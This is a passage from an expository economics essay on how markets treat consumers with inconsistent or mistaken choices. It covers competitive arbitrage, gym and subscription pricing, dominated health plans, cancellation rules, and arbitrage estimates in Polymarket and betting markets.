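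Competition limits the arbitrageurs' profits. Suppose a woman would sell her coat for $10 in the morning and pay $14 to have it back in the evening. A lone dealer can make $4 from her. But a rival would give her $11 for the coat, and another would sell it back for $13. If dealers compete until the coat has a single price of, say, $12, she sells it and buys it back at no loss.

Sugden doesn't judge this outcome by how well it satisfies her preferences, since she may not have stable ones. He asks what people had the opportunity to do. In Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, each person has a set of trades to choose from, and these sets together satisfy the opportunity criterion if they meet two conditions:

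- The trades people choose fit together, so that whatever some people acquire, others give up.
- If the sets leave out some other feasible combination of trades, at least one person would have no reason to make their part of it, because they could already get the same goods and have more money.

A lone dealer who buys coats at $10 and sells them at $14 fails this test. A direct sale at $12 would leave the original seller and the final buyer each $2 better off, but they have no opportunity to make one. A market with a single price of $12 passes. It doesn't offer a sale at $13, for example, but a buyer who can get a coat for $12 has no reason to pay $13.

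The proof assumes little about consumers. They must always prefer more money to less, and their behaviour must be predictable enough for traders to find prices at which supply equals demand. A person's choice between two options can still depend on what else is on offer. Sugden also proves that competitive equilibrium meets a stronger version of the criterion, which applies the test to every group within the economy and requires that each person can keep what they started with. The economy in this paper lasts one period, but *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2012) extends the approach to several periods in which people can store goods and change their minds.

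Sugden suggests that the 2004 result can be interpreted to mean that money pumps have "benign" overall effects in a competitive environment. But opportunity is a different standard from welfare. Laibson's second consumer had every opportunity to trade and still ended up worse off on all three days. She lacked the opportunity to restrict her own later choices, and Sugden's approach gives that opportunity no value.

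In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a reply to the economist Christian Schubert, Sugden defends this by describing a person who regards their future preferences as their own, whatever they turn out to be. Schubert objects that people sometimes want to constrain themselves. Sugden accepts that some do, for instance to resist an addictive product, and that competitive markets will supply ways to escape constraints as readily as the constraints themselves. In some cases, a constraint may therefore work only if the law prohibits certain voluntary trades. He thinks such cases are exceptional and that far more people choose inconsistently without wanting to be constrained.

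### Buyers who copy one earlier buyer

Laibson's consumer and the woman with the coat can both recognize the better of two offers. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) study people who find this difficult because they judge a lottery by the experience of one person who has already bought it. They buy it if that person's experience was good.

Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $1.20 half the time and nothing otherwise, so buyers lose 40 cents on average. Each newcomer asks one earlier buyer, chosen at random, and buys a ticket if that person won. Out of 1,000 newcomers, about 500 ask a winner and buy, and they lose about $200 in total. About half of these new buyers also win, so the next 1,000 newcomers are just as likely to ask a winner.

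The seller needs real winners to attract customers. If he cut the chance of winning from 50% to 10%, he would make 88 cents per ticket but sell only about 100 tickets to 1,000 newcomers, for a profit of $88. Price competition wouldn't limit him in the same way. If a rival sold the same ticket for 80 cents, his buyers would also win half the time, so he would attract no more of them unless newcomers compared prices as well as asking whether one person had won.

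Rubinstein and Spiegler show that people who follow this rule can also be exploited in a market, through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. In an invented example, an issuer sells a worthless certificate to Dan for $10 and buys it back for $12. Eve asks Dan how he did, hears that he made $2, and buys the certificate from the issuer for $12. Fay also asks Dan and pays Eve $14. Newcomers are scarce by the time Fay wants to sell, so she has to accept $9 from Gus, who has heard about Eve's profit. The next newcomer asks Fay, learns that she lost $5, and refuses to buy, which leaves Gus with the certificate.

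Dan and Eve each gained $2, Fay lost $5 and Gus lost $9, so the four of them together lost the $10 that the issuer gained. More trading among the buyers wouldn't change this total, because it only moves money between them. In this example, the issuer can take more only by selling more certificates or by trading again himself.

None of these people needs cyclic preferences to act as they do. Gus would rather have $9 than a worthless certificate, but he buys the certificate because he has drawn a conclusion from one person's luck.

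### What a better offer can't fix

Competition protects people by giving them better offers, so it works only if they can recognize those offers and are free to take them. Laibson's naive consumer is wrong about what she will want on day 2, but she knows what each bundle contains and can see that 5.9 units are more than 5.83. The lottery buyers are wrong about what they are buying, so a better offer may make no difference to them.

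People who mispredict their own behaviour can also be harmed if a contract keeps rivals out after they sign it. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, describe a credit market in which lenders compete until they make no profit, but each borrower is tied to one lender. The contract lets the borrower choose between repaying quickly and putting off part of the debt. When she signs, she gives both repayment periods equal weight. When the first repayment is due, she gives the later one only, say, half as much weight. She underestimates this change when she signs.

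Suppose that repaying an amount x reduces the borrower's enjoyment by x²/2, and that each unit she borrows is worth 1 to her. A borrower who knows her bias borrows 2 units and repays 1 in each period, so her benefit is 2 − ½ − ½ = 1. A borrower who underestimates her bias even slightly borrows 3 units, because the contract lets her settle the whole debt with a single early payment of about 1.73. But she ends up repaying 1 unit in the first period and 2 in the second, so her benefit is only 3 − ½ − 2 = ½. The lender can offer such a low early payment because she never makes it. Competition leaves him with no profit, since he gets back exactly what he lent, but she is still worse off than the borrower who knows her bias.

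Heidhues and colleagues also show how the threat of arbitrage, which usually removes excess profits in financial markets, can protect firms' profits from competition. Suppose a bank account costs $50 to run and brings in $200 in fees that customers overlook when they choose a bank. Competition should lead banks to return the $150 profit to customers by paying them to join. But this would also attract arbitrageurs, who would open an account for the $150 and avoid all the fees. If only one applicant in ten is a genuine customer, fees average $20 per applicant, which doesn't cover the $50 cost of the account. The banks therefore pay nothing to new customers and keep $150 per genuine customer.

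### Whether markets make people consistent

Laibson describes two arguments economists have used to dismiss inconsistent preferences. The first is that money pumps would bankrupt people with such preferences, who would then stop mattering to the economy. The second is that money pumps are rare in practice, so the preferences that allow them must be rare too. His theorem with Yariv weakens both arguments by showing that an inconsistent consumer in a competitive market can avoid being pumped and stay solvent. We therefore can't tell from the absence of money pumps whether consumers' preferences are consistent.

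Nau and McCardle (1991) argue that people come to appear rational by adapting to a market, inheriting and passing on informal rules through a process like natural selection. Losses could drive that process, but competition makes them smaller. Laibson's consumer loses almost 6% of what she has to the lone arbitrageur, which gives her a reason to change her behaviour, but she loses nothing when arbitrageurs compete. People quickly became more consistent in the arbitrage experiments, but they could trade only with the experimenter, so no rival could offer them a better price.

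## How firms profit from consumers' inconsistent choices

Health clubs compete for members, and most also sell single visits, but many members would save money by paying per visit. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England clubs over three years, using billing records and card swipes from every visit.

### Paying by the month

Two of the clubs charged $70 to $85 a month for a membership that continued until the member cancelled. A single visit cost $12, and a pass for ten visits cost $100. The 866 monthly members who had no subsidy from an employer spent an average of $75.26 a month in their first six months, and went 4.36 times a month:

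$75.26 ÷ 4.36 visits = about $17 per visit

This is 44% more than the single-visit price and over 70% more than the price with a ten-visit pass. Eighty per cent of these members would have saved money with passes. The monthly members who joined earliest spent an average of $1,423 over their whole membership and could have saved $614 of it. By the same measure, people who started with an annual contract broke even on average, partly because their contract expired automatically after twelve months.

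The members could have lost this money without cyclic preferences, simply by overestimating how often they would go. The membership makes sense for someone who expects to go nine or ten times a month, but the pass is cheaper for someone who expects to go four times. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 health-club users in a Californian shopping mall how often they would go in the next month. Their average answer was 9.5 visits, while members of the New England clubs averaged 4.17, though this comparison is indirect because the groups were different. When the researchers told the same 48 people to assume five visits a month, 30 chose the ten-visit pass over a $70 membership, so most could compare the prices correctly once they had a realistic forecast.

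A person who foresees her own laziness might overpay for a monthly membership on purpose, because each visit is then free and she has one less excuse to stay at home. This could explain paying $17 a visit, but not why members kept paying after they stopped going. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. Cancelling took a letter or a trip to the club. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that even if this was more than $10 worth of trouble on four days out of five, a member with accurate expectations would have put it off for only about four days on average.

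They think the simplest explanation is that members overestimate their future self-control or efficiency. Such members would expect to go more often than they do and to cancel promptly when they stop going, like the naive agent who keeps putting off a report. Pressure from the clubs' sales staff could also explain most of the findings, though not the mall users' high forecasts.

### Health plans that cost more at every level of illness

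A customer can also lose money without mispredicting anything. American employers often let staff choose between health plans with different premiums and deductibles (the amount a patient must pay before the insurer starts paying). The table compares two such plans, using invented numbers and assuming that the insurer pays everything above the deductible.

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with a $2,400 premium and a $500 deductible | Total cost with a $1,400 premium and a $1,250 deductible |
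|---|---|---|
| None | $2,400 | $1,400 |
| $500 | $2,900 | $1,900 |
| $1,250 or more | $2,900 | $2,650 |

The low-deductible plan costs $1,000 more in premiums and saves the employee at most $750. It is a dominated choice because the other plan is cheaper no matter how ill the employee gets.

In *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor (2022) estimate that at roughly half of the firms they studied, the high-deductible plan financially dominates the low-deductible one. An employee who chose the high-deductible plan could typically expect to save more than $500 a year, often with no increase in financial risk. Many employees choose dominated plans anyway, and Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) reported that most staff at one large American firm had done so.

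An employee who picks the low-deductible plan because it sounds safer, but would switch after seeing the table, has failed to compare the plans. Like the hospital administrator who pays for the transplant, he has no cyclic preferences for anyone to exploit. He can still lose $500 every year because he is offered the same plans at each enrolment.

It isn't obvious that anyone is exploiting an employee who overpays for a low-deductible health plan. Liu and Sydnor present evidence that menus with such overpriced plans may arise when employers pass on the difference in average costs between plans. People who expect large medical bills tend to want low deductibles, so the staff in those plans cost more to insure. If an employer adds the whole difference to the premium, the plan can become a bad bargain even for the people with the largest bills. Part of what one employee overpays may then go towards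 a colleague's insurance.

### Subscriptions that renew unless cancelled

To measure how much sellers gain from automatic renewal, researchers need to see what subscribers do when they have to decide whether to renew. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, observed such decisions in the records of a large American payment card network. When a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card, the customer usually has to give the new details to each subscription service. For about a month, doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it.

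They followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large services, which their agreement with the network doesn't let them name. Each subscriber's card came up for replacement 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. Around the replacement, the share of the original subscribers who remained fell by 8 percentage points a month, compared with 2 points in other months. Customers bought groceries with the new card as often as with the old one, so they hadn't simply moved their spending to another card.

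Einav and his co-authors then fitted a model in which the value of the service to each subscriber drifts up and down from month to month. A subscriber who is paying attention cancels as soon as that value drops below the price. In any month, however, he pays attention only with probability λ, except when his card changes. If he has lost interest for good, the expected number of payments he makes before he notices is:

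(1 − λ) / λ

The average estimate of λ was 0.18, which gives between four and five unwanted payments, or about $68 for a service that costs $15 a month. For the service with the least attentive subscribers, λ was 0.045, which gives 21 payments.

In this model, inattention raises the services' revenue from a given set of initial subscribers by 87% on average, with increases ranging from 14% to 230%. At the top of that range, subscribers stay for an average of 14.2 months, but would stay for only 3.9 months if they were always attentive. The model assumes that anyone who cancels never comes back.

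The subscribers lose less than the sellers gain in revenue. If a service that costs $15 is still worth $10 to someone who has forgotten about it, each extra payment leaves him only $5 worse off.

A subscriber may also know exactly what he is paying for and find it too much trouble to cancel. This explanation fits the data almost as well as inattention does, and if it is right, the trouble of cancelling raises revenue by 120% on average. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more. They cite a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions, and the average respondent spent more than three times their first estimate. Some people foresee the problem. In a field experiment with a European newspaper, which Einav and colleagues describe, fewer readers signed up for an offer that renewed automatically than for one that ended by itself.

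Neither explanation requires a cyclic preference, but automatic renewal makes it much easier to meet the last of the five conditions, that the agent keeps accepting. A subscriber accepts the next month by doing nothing and has to make an effort to refuse. The trading costs that would discourage an agent from trading with a dealer instead discourage the customer from leaving.

### Low introductory rates on credit

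Credit cards with a low introductory rate earn money from borrowers who plan to repay early and then don't. Suppose a woman owes $1,000 and can choose between a card that charges nothing for six months and then 2% a month, and one that charges 1% a month throughout. She plans to repay everything after six months, which would cost her nothing on the first card and $60 on the second, so she takes the first. But she takes 18 months to repay. Without compounding, she pays 12 × $20 = $240 in interest, when the second card would have cost her 18 × $10 = $180.

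Heidhues and Kőszegi set out the theory behind such contracts in 2010. The borrower described earlier, who took a larger loan because she expected to settle it with one early payment, makes the mistake they model. Their model of a credit market shows how the loss can arise but doesn't measure what real borrowers lose. DellaVigna and Malmendier mention evidence from the credit card industry that is consistent with their findings on gyms.

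This case comes closer to inconsistent preferences than the other three, because the borrower may really change her mind. When she signs, she prefers repaying in month six to repaying in month 18, but when month six arrives, she prefers to wait. Like Laibson's three-day consumer, she has a consistent ranking on each date. If she knew in advance that she would wait, she would take the card with the steady rate.

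### Products that come close to a circle

In all four of these practices, the customer loses money on a series of separate purchases, not through a cycle of swaps that ends where it began. A month at the gym or a year of insurance can't be handed back once it is over. Customers who leave a seller and return are closer to a money pump.

The New England clubs recorded 8,273 periods of membership for 7,752 people, so at most 521 people, or about 7%, left and came back. A club could charge these people each time they rejoined, since joining fees ran up to $150, but only 14% of members paid any joining fee and the average was $4. Returning members therefore paid very little in joining fees compared with the hundreds of dollars that monthly members lost by overestimating their visits.

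Einav and colleagues note that about 20% of the accounts that dropped a subscription service for two months or more returned to it during the 25-month study. But a viewer who cancels a streaming service in March and rejoins in September for a new series has paid for the months he used. Even if he keeps doing this, he loses money only if he pays something extra to leave or return.

With trade-ins, the customer does pay at each step. Suppose a driver swaps his van for a small car, and two years later swaps the small car for a van like the first. If the dealer makes $2,000 on each exchange, the driver has paid $4,000 to get back to a van. This looks like a money pump, but it is one only if his preferences were cyclic all along. If instead his children left home and then moved back, he bought what he needed each time, though the dealer still made $4,000.

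Switching back and forth between cards can even save the customer money. The woman with the $1,000 debt could move it to a rival card when her first introductory rate runs out, then move it back six months later if the first lender offers her the low rate again. If each transfer costs 3%, she pays $60 over 18 months, compared with $180 on the steady card or $240 if she stays where she is.

### Profiting without knowing the customer

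The dealer in the three-good example has to know which way the agent's cycle runs, but a gym owner doesn't need this kind of information about any member, because customers sort themselves by choosing from the same menu.

Suppose a club charges $80 for a month or $10 for a visit, so that the membership is worth buying for more than eight visits. A man who expects to go ten times buys the membership, goes four times, and pays $80 for visits that would have cost him $40. A woman who expects to go four times pays by the visit, goes twelve times, and spends $120 when $80 would have been enough. The club earns $40 from each mistake, although they are opposite mistakes and it couldn't have told in advance who would make which. (She could limit her loss by switching to a membership partway through the month.)

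So the third of the five conditions can hold even if offers aren't tailored to each agent. An offer can suit an error that many people make, or the menu can be wide enough that people with different errors each find an option that is bad for them. A firm can learn what it needs from aggregate data. If a club's members visit half as often as the average newcomer expects, the club knows that a monthly fee will sell well, even if it has never asked anyone about their plans.

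A shop could profit from cyclic preferences in the same way. If it always offered to swap any of A, B and C for any other for $1, a customer whose cycle ran in either direction could make all three trades he wanted, and the shopkeeper wouldn't need to know the direction. Customers with consistent preferences would trade at most once. But the shop would need enough customers with cycles among those same three goods, and it would have to keep them from finding a better offer elsewhere. Gyms don't have the first problem, because everyone who considers joining has to guess how often they will go.

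Some sellers now also know a lot about each customer. According to Palomarez, in *Trump FTC Disappoints with Khan-tinued Biz Reg*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has issued a draft statement on firms that use personal data to set individual prices. In it, the agency warns that firms may be breaking the law if they don't tell customers how they use the data. Palomarez objects that the statement would cover ordinary discounts for new or loyal customers, and that most people would click through another notice without reading it. A firm with such data could choose its offers to exploit one person's mistakes, as the dealer in the thought experiment does, but it could also use the data to win a customer over with a lower price.

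### Why rivals don't explain the mistake

In 2006, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why a competitor often wouldn't profit from advertising the mistake to win customers. In an invented example, a hotel room costs $100 to provide, and hotels sell it for $80. They make up the difference with $40 of extra charges for things like telephone calls and minibar drinks. Half the guests don't think about these charges when they book, and end up paying them. The other half go to $5 worth of trouble to avoid them. On average the hotel gets $80 + $20 = $100 per guest, so competition has already removed its profit.

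A new hotel opens with a price of $100, no extra charges, and an advertisement explaining how the other hotels charge for extras. A guest who used to pay one of them $120 learns about the charges from the advertisement. He can now pay $100 at the new hotel, or pay $80 at one of the others and go to $5 worth of trouble to avoid the extras. He chooses the second option because it comes to only $85. The new hotel has paid to educate him without winning his business, and the rival he books with now loses $20 on him.

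The result depends on how easily people can avoid the charges once they know about them. If avoiding them took $25 worth of trouble, the educated guest would prefer to pay the honest hotel's $100. Firms can also sell the education itself. Einav and colleagues mention several new companies that charge a subscription fee to find and cancel people's unwanted subscriptions.

The gym example shows that consumers may pass up a better offer even when it is on the same price list. DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 97 health clubs in the Boston area and found that 87 sold monthly contracts and 82 let people pay by the visit. To win over members who were overpaying, a club would have had to offer them the pay-per-visit option that most clubs already sold. It would also have had to persuade them that they would exercise less than they hoped, which is a difficult way to attract customers to a gym.

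### Customers who gain

These prices help some customers. In the hotel example, a guest who avoids the charges spends $85 in money and trouble on a room that would cost $100 if all hotels were honest. He gains $15, the inattentive guest loses $20, and the remaining $5 is the first guest's trouble. Most of the inattentive guest's loss therefore goes to the other guest, and the hotel keeps none of it.

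Something similar may happen at the gym. A fifth of the unsubsidized monthly members paid about $10 a visit or less, and a tenth paid less than $8, so these members had chosen the right contract. We can't tell from the attendance records whether they also benefited from other people's mistakes, because that depends on what the clubs would have charged if everyone had gone as often as they expected to. The borrower who repays her card within six months gains more clearly, since she gets a free loan that other borrowers help to pay for.

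I don't think this reply removes the objection to such pricing, because it matters who is paying for whom. In a 2023 version of their paper, Einav and colleagues estimated that inattention was higher among people who had taken cash advances on their cards, which they treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. If that holds more widely, the customers who gain from these prices are mostly those already good at managing money.

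### Rules on cancelling

American regulators have concentrated on making subscriptions easier to cancel. The FTC finalized a "click-to-cancel" rule in October 2024. According to Mondaq's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), it would have required firms to disclose the main terms before billing, get separate consent to repeated charges, and make cancelling at least as simple as signing up.

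The rule never took full effect. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged it, as Public Citizen recounts in *FTC restarts rulemaking on subscription practices*, and a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. The judges found that the FTC had failed to carry out a legally required preliminary analysis, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026). Their decision brought back a 1973 rule that applies to product-of-the-month plans, in which a company sends goods and bills for them unless the customer refuses in time, as Steptoe explains in *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026).

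The FTC can still act against individual firms under older laws, and Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) reports that the agency has won major settlements this way. Amazon settled with the FTC in 2025 over how it enrolled people in its Prime subscription and how it let them cancel. BCLP's *I'm Not Dead Yet* (2026) notes that the FTC also brought a case against Uber's subscription service that year.

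In March 2026, the FTC started over by asking the public whether it should write a new rule and what to put in it. According to Mondaq's summary, written before the New York rule took effect, the commission had not announced a replacement or a timetable. About 30 states have their own laws on automatic renewal or cancellation.

New York City's rule, the first by an American city, took effect on October 1, 2026. Firms must let customers cancel as simply as they signed up and by the same means, and must offer an online method even to people who enrolled in person. They may not hang up on customers who call to cancel, or delay their requests without good reason. If a subscription begins with a paid term of at least a year and renews for six months or more, the firm must also send a notice before the deadline for cancelling.

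How much customers save when cancelling becomes easier depends on why they fail to cancel. An easier procedure helps a gym member who has been meaning to leave, but not someone who has forgotten that he subscribes. Einav and colleagues estimate that a stronger measure, ending subscriptions every six months unless the customer chooses to continue, would remove 45% of the extra revenue if the cause is inattention and 48% if it is the trouble of cancelling. These figures assume that firms would not change their prices and that the same people would sign up.

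## Inconsistent odds in prediction markets and betting exchanges

In a prediction market, customers set the prices by trading shares in future events with each other, and nobody is responsible for keeping those prices consistent. A YES share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a NO share does the reverse. If a YES share in rain tomorrow costs 30 cents, people usually read the price as a 30% chance of rain.

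A football match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win. A YES share in one of these outcomes pays $1 if it happens and nothing otherwise. Exactly one of them will happen, so one share in each always pays $1 in total, and the three prices should sum to $1. Suppose the prices are 46, 27 and 24 cents, which sum to 97 cents. A trader who buys 100 of each share pays $97 and collects $100 whatever the result.

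A trader can also gain if the prices sum to more than $1. If buyers will pay 50, 28 and 25 cents for the YES shares, the total is $1.03. A YES share and a NO share in the same outcome together always pay $1, so someone willing to buy YES for 50 cents is in effect willing to sell NO for 50 cents. The three NO shares therefore cost 50, 72 and 75 cents, or $1.97. Two of the three outcomes won't happen, so the three NO shares pay $2 in total.

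Such prices can arise even if every trader's beliefs are consistent, since each offer may come from a different person, as with the two bookmakers who sold tickets on the weather. They should attract arbitrageurs, who can profit without knowing anything about football. If the gains are still there an hour later, something is stopping people from collecting them.

### Bookmakers and betting exchanges

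A single bookmaker prevents this trade by charging more than $1 for the basket. Decimal odds of 2.00 mean that a $1 bet returns $2, so a $1 payout costs 50 cents. At odds of 2.00, 3.33 and 4.00 on the three results, the basket costs 50 + 30 + 25 cents, or $1.05. A customer who buys it loses 5 cents, and he can't profit by selling it because the bookmaker doesn't buy bets.

The usual calculation puts a customer's expected loss at 5 cents in every $1.05, or 4.8%. Whelan's *Research on Economics of Sports Betting* summarizes a 2025 paper he wrote with Tadgh Hegarty, which found that people lose more than this on the average bet. That can happen if the bookmaker overcharges most for unlikely results. For example, if the true chances of a home win, a draw and an away win are 49%, 28.5% and 22.5%, customers can expect to lose 2%, 5% and 10% of what they stake on those results, for an average of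 5.7%.

The margin protects bookmakers less when their prices differ. If a second bookmaker charges 55, 31 and 19 cents, his basket also costs $1.05, but a customer who buys each bet where it is cheapest pays 50 + 30 + 19 = 99 cents.

Bookmakers can also protect themselves by refusing customers. Some change their odds rarely and restrict people who seem well informed, while others adjust their odds often and restrict few people. An arbitrageur often needs to bet with a bookmaker of the first kind, whose odds are out of line with the market because they haven't changed. That bookmaker may let him bet only a few dollars, or nothing.

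On a betting exchange, customers bet against each other and the exchange charges a commission. Andrew Black, who founded the exchange Betfair, told van der Sluijs in an interview for a student thesis that he expected some arbitrage to continue. He didn't expect anyone to make much money from it, because bookmakers would limit or close the accounts. He said that Betfair didn't ban arbitrageurs, although processing their many orders did it some harm, and that it had rules for people who bet very often. This is one executive's opinion, not a measurement, but Betfair had less reason than a bookmaker to turn arbitrageurs away, because their winnings came from its other customers.

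Commission can take most of the gain from inconsistent odds. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 2.20 on the home side, and a trader can bet against that side on an exchange at 2.10. If he stakes $100 with the bookmaker and accepts a $104.76 bet on the exchange, he gains $4.76 whoever wins. With a 5% commission on exchange winnings, he can lock in at most $1.95, and he needs about $218 to cover both bets. If the bookmaker limits him to a $10 bet, he makes about 20 cents.

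### Two estimates of the gains on Polymarket

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, settles its trades on a blockchain, which publicly records what each account bought and sold. Researchers can therefore look for people who collected these gains, as well as for the prices that made them possible.

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, studied markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. They call each yes-or-no question a condition, so a market on our football match would have three. They found at least one opportunity in 7,051 of 17,218 conditions (41%) and in 662 of 1,578 multi-outcome markets (42%). They estimate that traders extracted $39.6 million, as follows:

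| Method | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Buying YES and NO in one condition for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| Selling YES and NO in one condition for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
| Buying YES shares across the outcomes of a market | $11.1 million |
| Buying NO shares across the outcomes of a market | $17.3 million |
| Selling shares across the outcomes of a market | $0.6 million |

The researchers also searched for pairs of separate markets with logically connected outcomes, such as one on who would win an election and another on the winning margin. A language model picked out candidates from over 46,000 pairs of 2024 American election markets, and the researchers confirmed 13 by hand. Traders made only about $95,000 from these.

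Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted a gain only if they could identify how the trader had secured it. For the same twelve months, they found $291,424 in such gains. Across all the periods they studied, which include Polymarket's earlier trading system and events listed up to the end of 2025, they found $1.12 million.

Even the larger estimate is only about 1% of the over $3.7 billion that Polymarket users traded during the 2024 elections. But the first estimate is 136 times the second, so they imply very different amounts of money available to an arbitrageur from inconsistent prices.

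### Why the estimates differ so much

Saguillo and his co-authors looked for opportunities using the prices of completed trades. They averaged the prices in each block of the blockchain, which covers about two seconds, and if nobody traded a share, they carried its last price forward for up to two and a half hours. Suppose a share in the draw last sold for 19 cents an hour ago, but after a late equalizer nobody will sell one for less than 30. If the other two shares have just sold for 46 and 24 cents, the basket appears to cost 89 cents but really costs $1. After two and a half hours without a trade, they set the price to zero, which could make a basket look even cheaper. They counted only gaps of at least 5 cents on the dollar, to focus on opportunities that paid well for the risk, but an old price can easily be wrong by that much.

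Old prices affect the 7,051 conditions and 662 markets more than the $39.6 million, because the study calculated profits from what each account actually paid. The time window matters more for the profits. The study treated all of an account's purchases within about an hour as part of one strategy. If a trader buys YES for 45 cents and half an hour later buys NO for 50, he has paid 95 cents for a certain dollar. But he could buy NO for 50 cents only because YES had risen to about 50. If YES had fallen to 40, NO would have cost about 60 and the pair $1.05. His profit came from a successful bet on the price. A total that includes only the pairs bought for less than $1 leaves out the people who lost the same bet.

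Gebele and colleagues set much shorter time limits. A trader had to buy a complete basket within ten minutes, or acquire the shares within about ten seconds of exchanging them through a Polymarket tool described below. Prices can still move within ten minutes, so some of the gains may have been luck.

The two studies also differ in how they treat outcomes a trader didn't buy. Saguillo and colleagues let a trader skip unlikely outcomes and added the estimated cost of the missing shares. In a race with five candidates, someone might buy shares in the four leading ones for 93 cents when the fifth costs 2 cents. This counts as a gain because the full basket would cost 95 cents, less than its one-dollar payout. But the trader loses all 93 cents if the fifth candidate wins. Gebele and colleagues required a share in every outcome when a trader held the basket to the end.

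They also excluded every trade that paired YES and NO in the same condition. Polymarket keeps a single list of orders for both, so an offer to buy YES at 40 cents also appears as an offer to sell NO at 60. Nobody can normally buy the two together for less than $1, because the system would already have matched those offers with each other. To check this, the researchers rebuilt the YES and NO lists from 308 million messages sent over a week in May 2026. The lists mirrored each other except in 20 isolated cases, which the researchers attributed to faults in the data feed.

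Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, also found almost none of these opportunities. In 75 million snapshots of the orders on 173 basketball games, there were only seven cases in which a trader could have bought or sold both sides of one market at a profit. Trading $100 each time would have made $210 in total. Gebele and colleagues suspect that faults in the data can produce even such rare cases.

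Without the YES/NO pairs, the larger estimate would fall by $10.6 million to $29 million, which is still about 100 times the smaller estimate of $291,424. Most of the difference must therefore come from the time windows, the missing outcomes and the requirement to identify how the trader secured the gain.

The smaller figure is the more convincing estimate of what a trader could take without risk, though it is probably too low. The ten-second limit would exclude an arbitrageur who spent half an hour collecting NO shares at good prices and then exchanged them, even if he had planned the whole trade. The larger figure is better described as what traders made from combinations that turned out to cost less than they paid out.

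### Why some gaps stay open

The ease of collecting a gain depends on whether the prices sum to more or less than $1. In the football market where buyers pay 50, 28 and 25 cents for YES, a trader can buy NO on the home win for 50 cents and NO on the draw for 72, or $1.22 together. They pay as follows:

| Result | NO on home win | NO on draw | Total | $1 plus a YES share in an away win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
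| Home win | $0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Draw | $1 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Away win | $1 | $1 | $2 | $2 |

The last two columns are the same, and Polymarket's NegRisk Adapter lets the trader exchange the two NO shares for $1 and a YES share in an away win. He sells that share for 25 cents, so he has $1.25 and a profit of 3 cents before the match starts.

The tool doesn't work in the other direction. A trader who buys all three YES shares for 97 cents normally has to wait for the result to get his dollar. If the wait matters, we would expect prices to sum to less than $1 more often than to more than $1.

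Gebele and colleagues studied a sample of order books from April and May 2026. They counted an episode whenever prices would allow a gain after fees, and treated it as the same episode until the gain disappeared. They found 2,098 episodes on the side without a conversion tool and 36 on the side with one. Under Polymarket's earlier trading system, which had no such tool, the two sides had similar numbers. The researchers don't claim to have proved that the tool caused the change, because how people traded and how much they traded also differed between the periods.

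They report how long 624 episodes lasted, using data from separate one-hour windows. Of these, 366 were visible in both the first and last five minutes of a window, so they lasted at least 50 minutes. That is more than half, so the median for all 624 is also at least 50 minutes. Among the episodes they could time exactly, which exclude all the longest ones, the median was 16 seconds for the 253 on the side without a tool and 8 seconds for the five on the other side. Five episodes are too few for a useful comparison.

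Some gaps may stay open because they are too small to be worth trading on. Cheng and colleagues looked at pairs of basketball bets such as "the Lakers win" and "the Celtics win or lose by one point". At least one of these bets must pay $1, and both pay if the Lakers win by exactly one point. They found 290 occasions when such a pair cost less than $1, nearly all of them during play, with a median duration of 16 seconds. None of these pairs paid twice. They checked prices only every few seconds, so they would have missed the shortest gaps. The typical return was about 1%, and in over three quarters of cases a trader could buy an average of only 14.8 pairs, for a profit of about 15 cents.

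### Money held until the event is settled

A trader who buys 100 baskets at 97 cents can't use his $97 until the event is over and the platform has confirmed the result. His $3 profit is a very good return if that takes a week, but over a year it is only 3.1%, less than he would earn in a savings account at 4%. At that savings rate, he would pay no more than about 96 cents for a dollar due in a year, even if he were certain of getting it.

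Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give the example of a Polymarket question on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, a NO share cost about 96 cents. Read as a probability, this gives the Second Coming a 4% chance. But someone who bought $1,000 of NO shares would have made only about 4.2%, after leaving the money there for most of the year. The researchers therefore treat a price as a probability with a discount for the wait:

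price = probability of payment × D(time until payment)

The discount factor D is 1 for an immediate payment and usually falls as the wait gets longer. The estimate of D is based on shares that stayed above 90 cents for at least a week without a later reversal, using the highest prices at each distance from settlement. Traders earned an estimated average of 3.1% to 6.9% a year for waiting, depending on how strictly "highest" was defined. These figures may be slightly too high, because some of the discount could reflect doubt about the outcome.

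The discount for delayed payment also explains much of an apparent error in the market's forecasts. Among shares that cost at least 90 cents, prices understate how often the events happen, and the gap is larger when payment is a long way off. Adjusting for the wait removes 48% to 88% of this pattern. So when the prices of a full set of outcomes sum to 97 cents a year before the result, the traders may all be consistent. Accepting 3 cents less to have the money now is a sensible trade, so the seller hasn't made a dominated choice.

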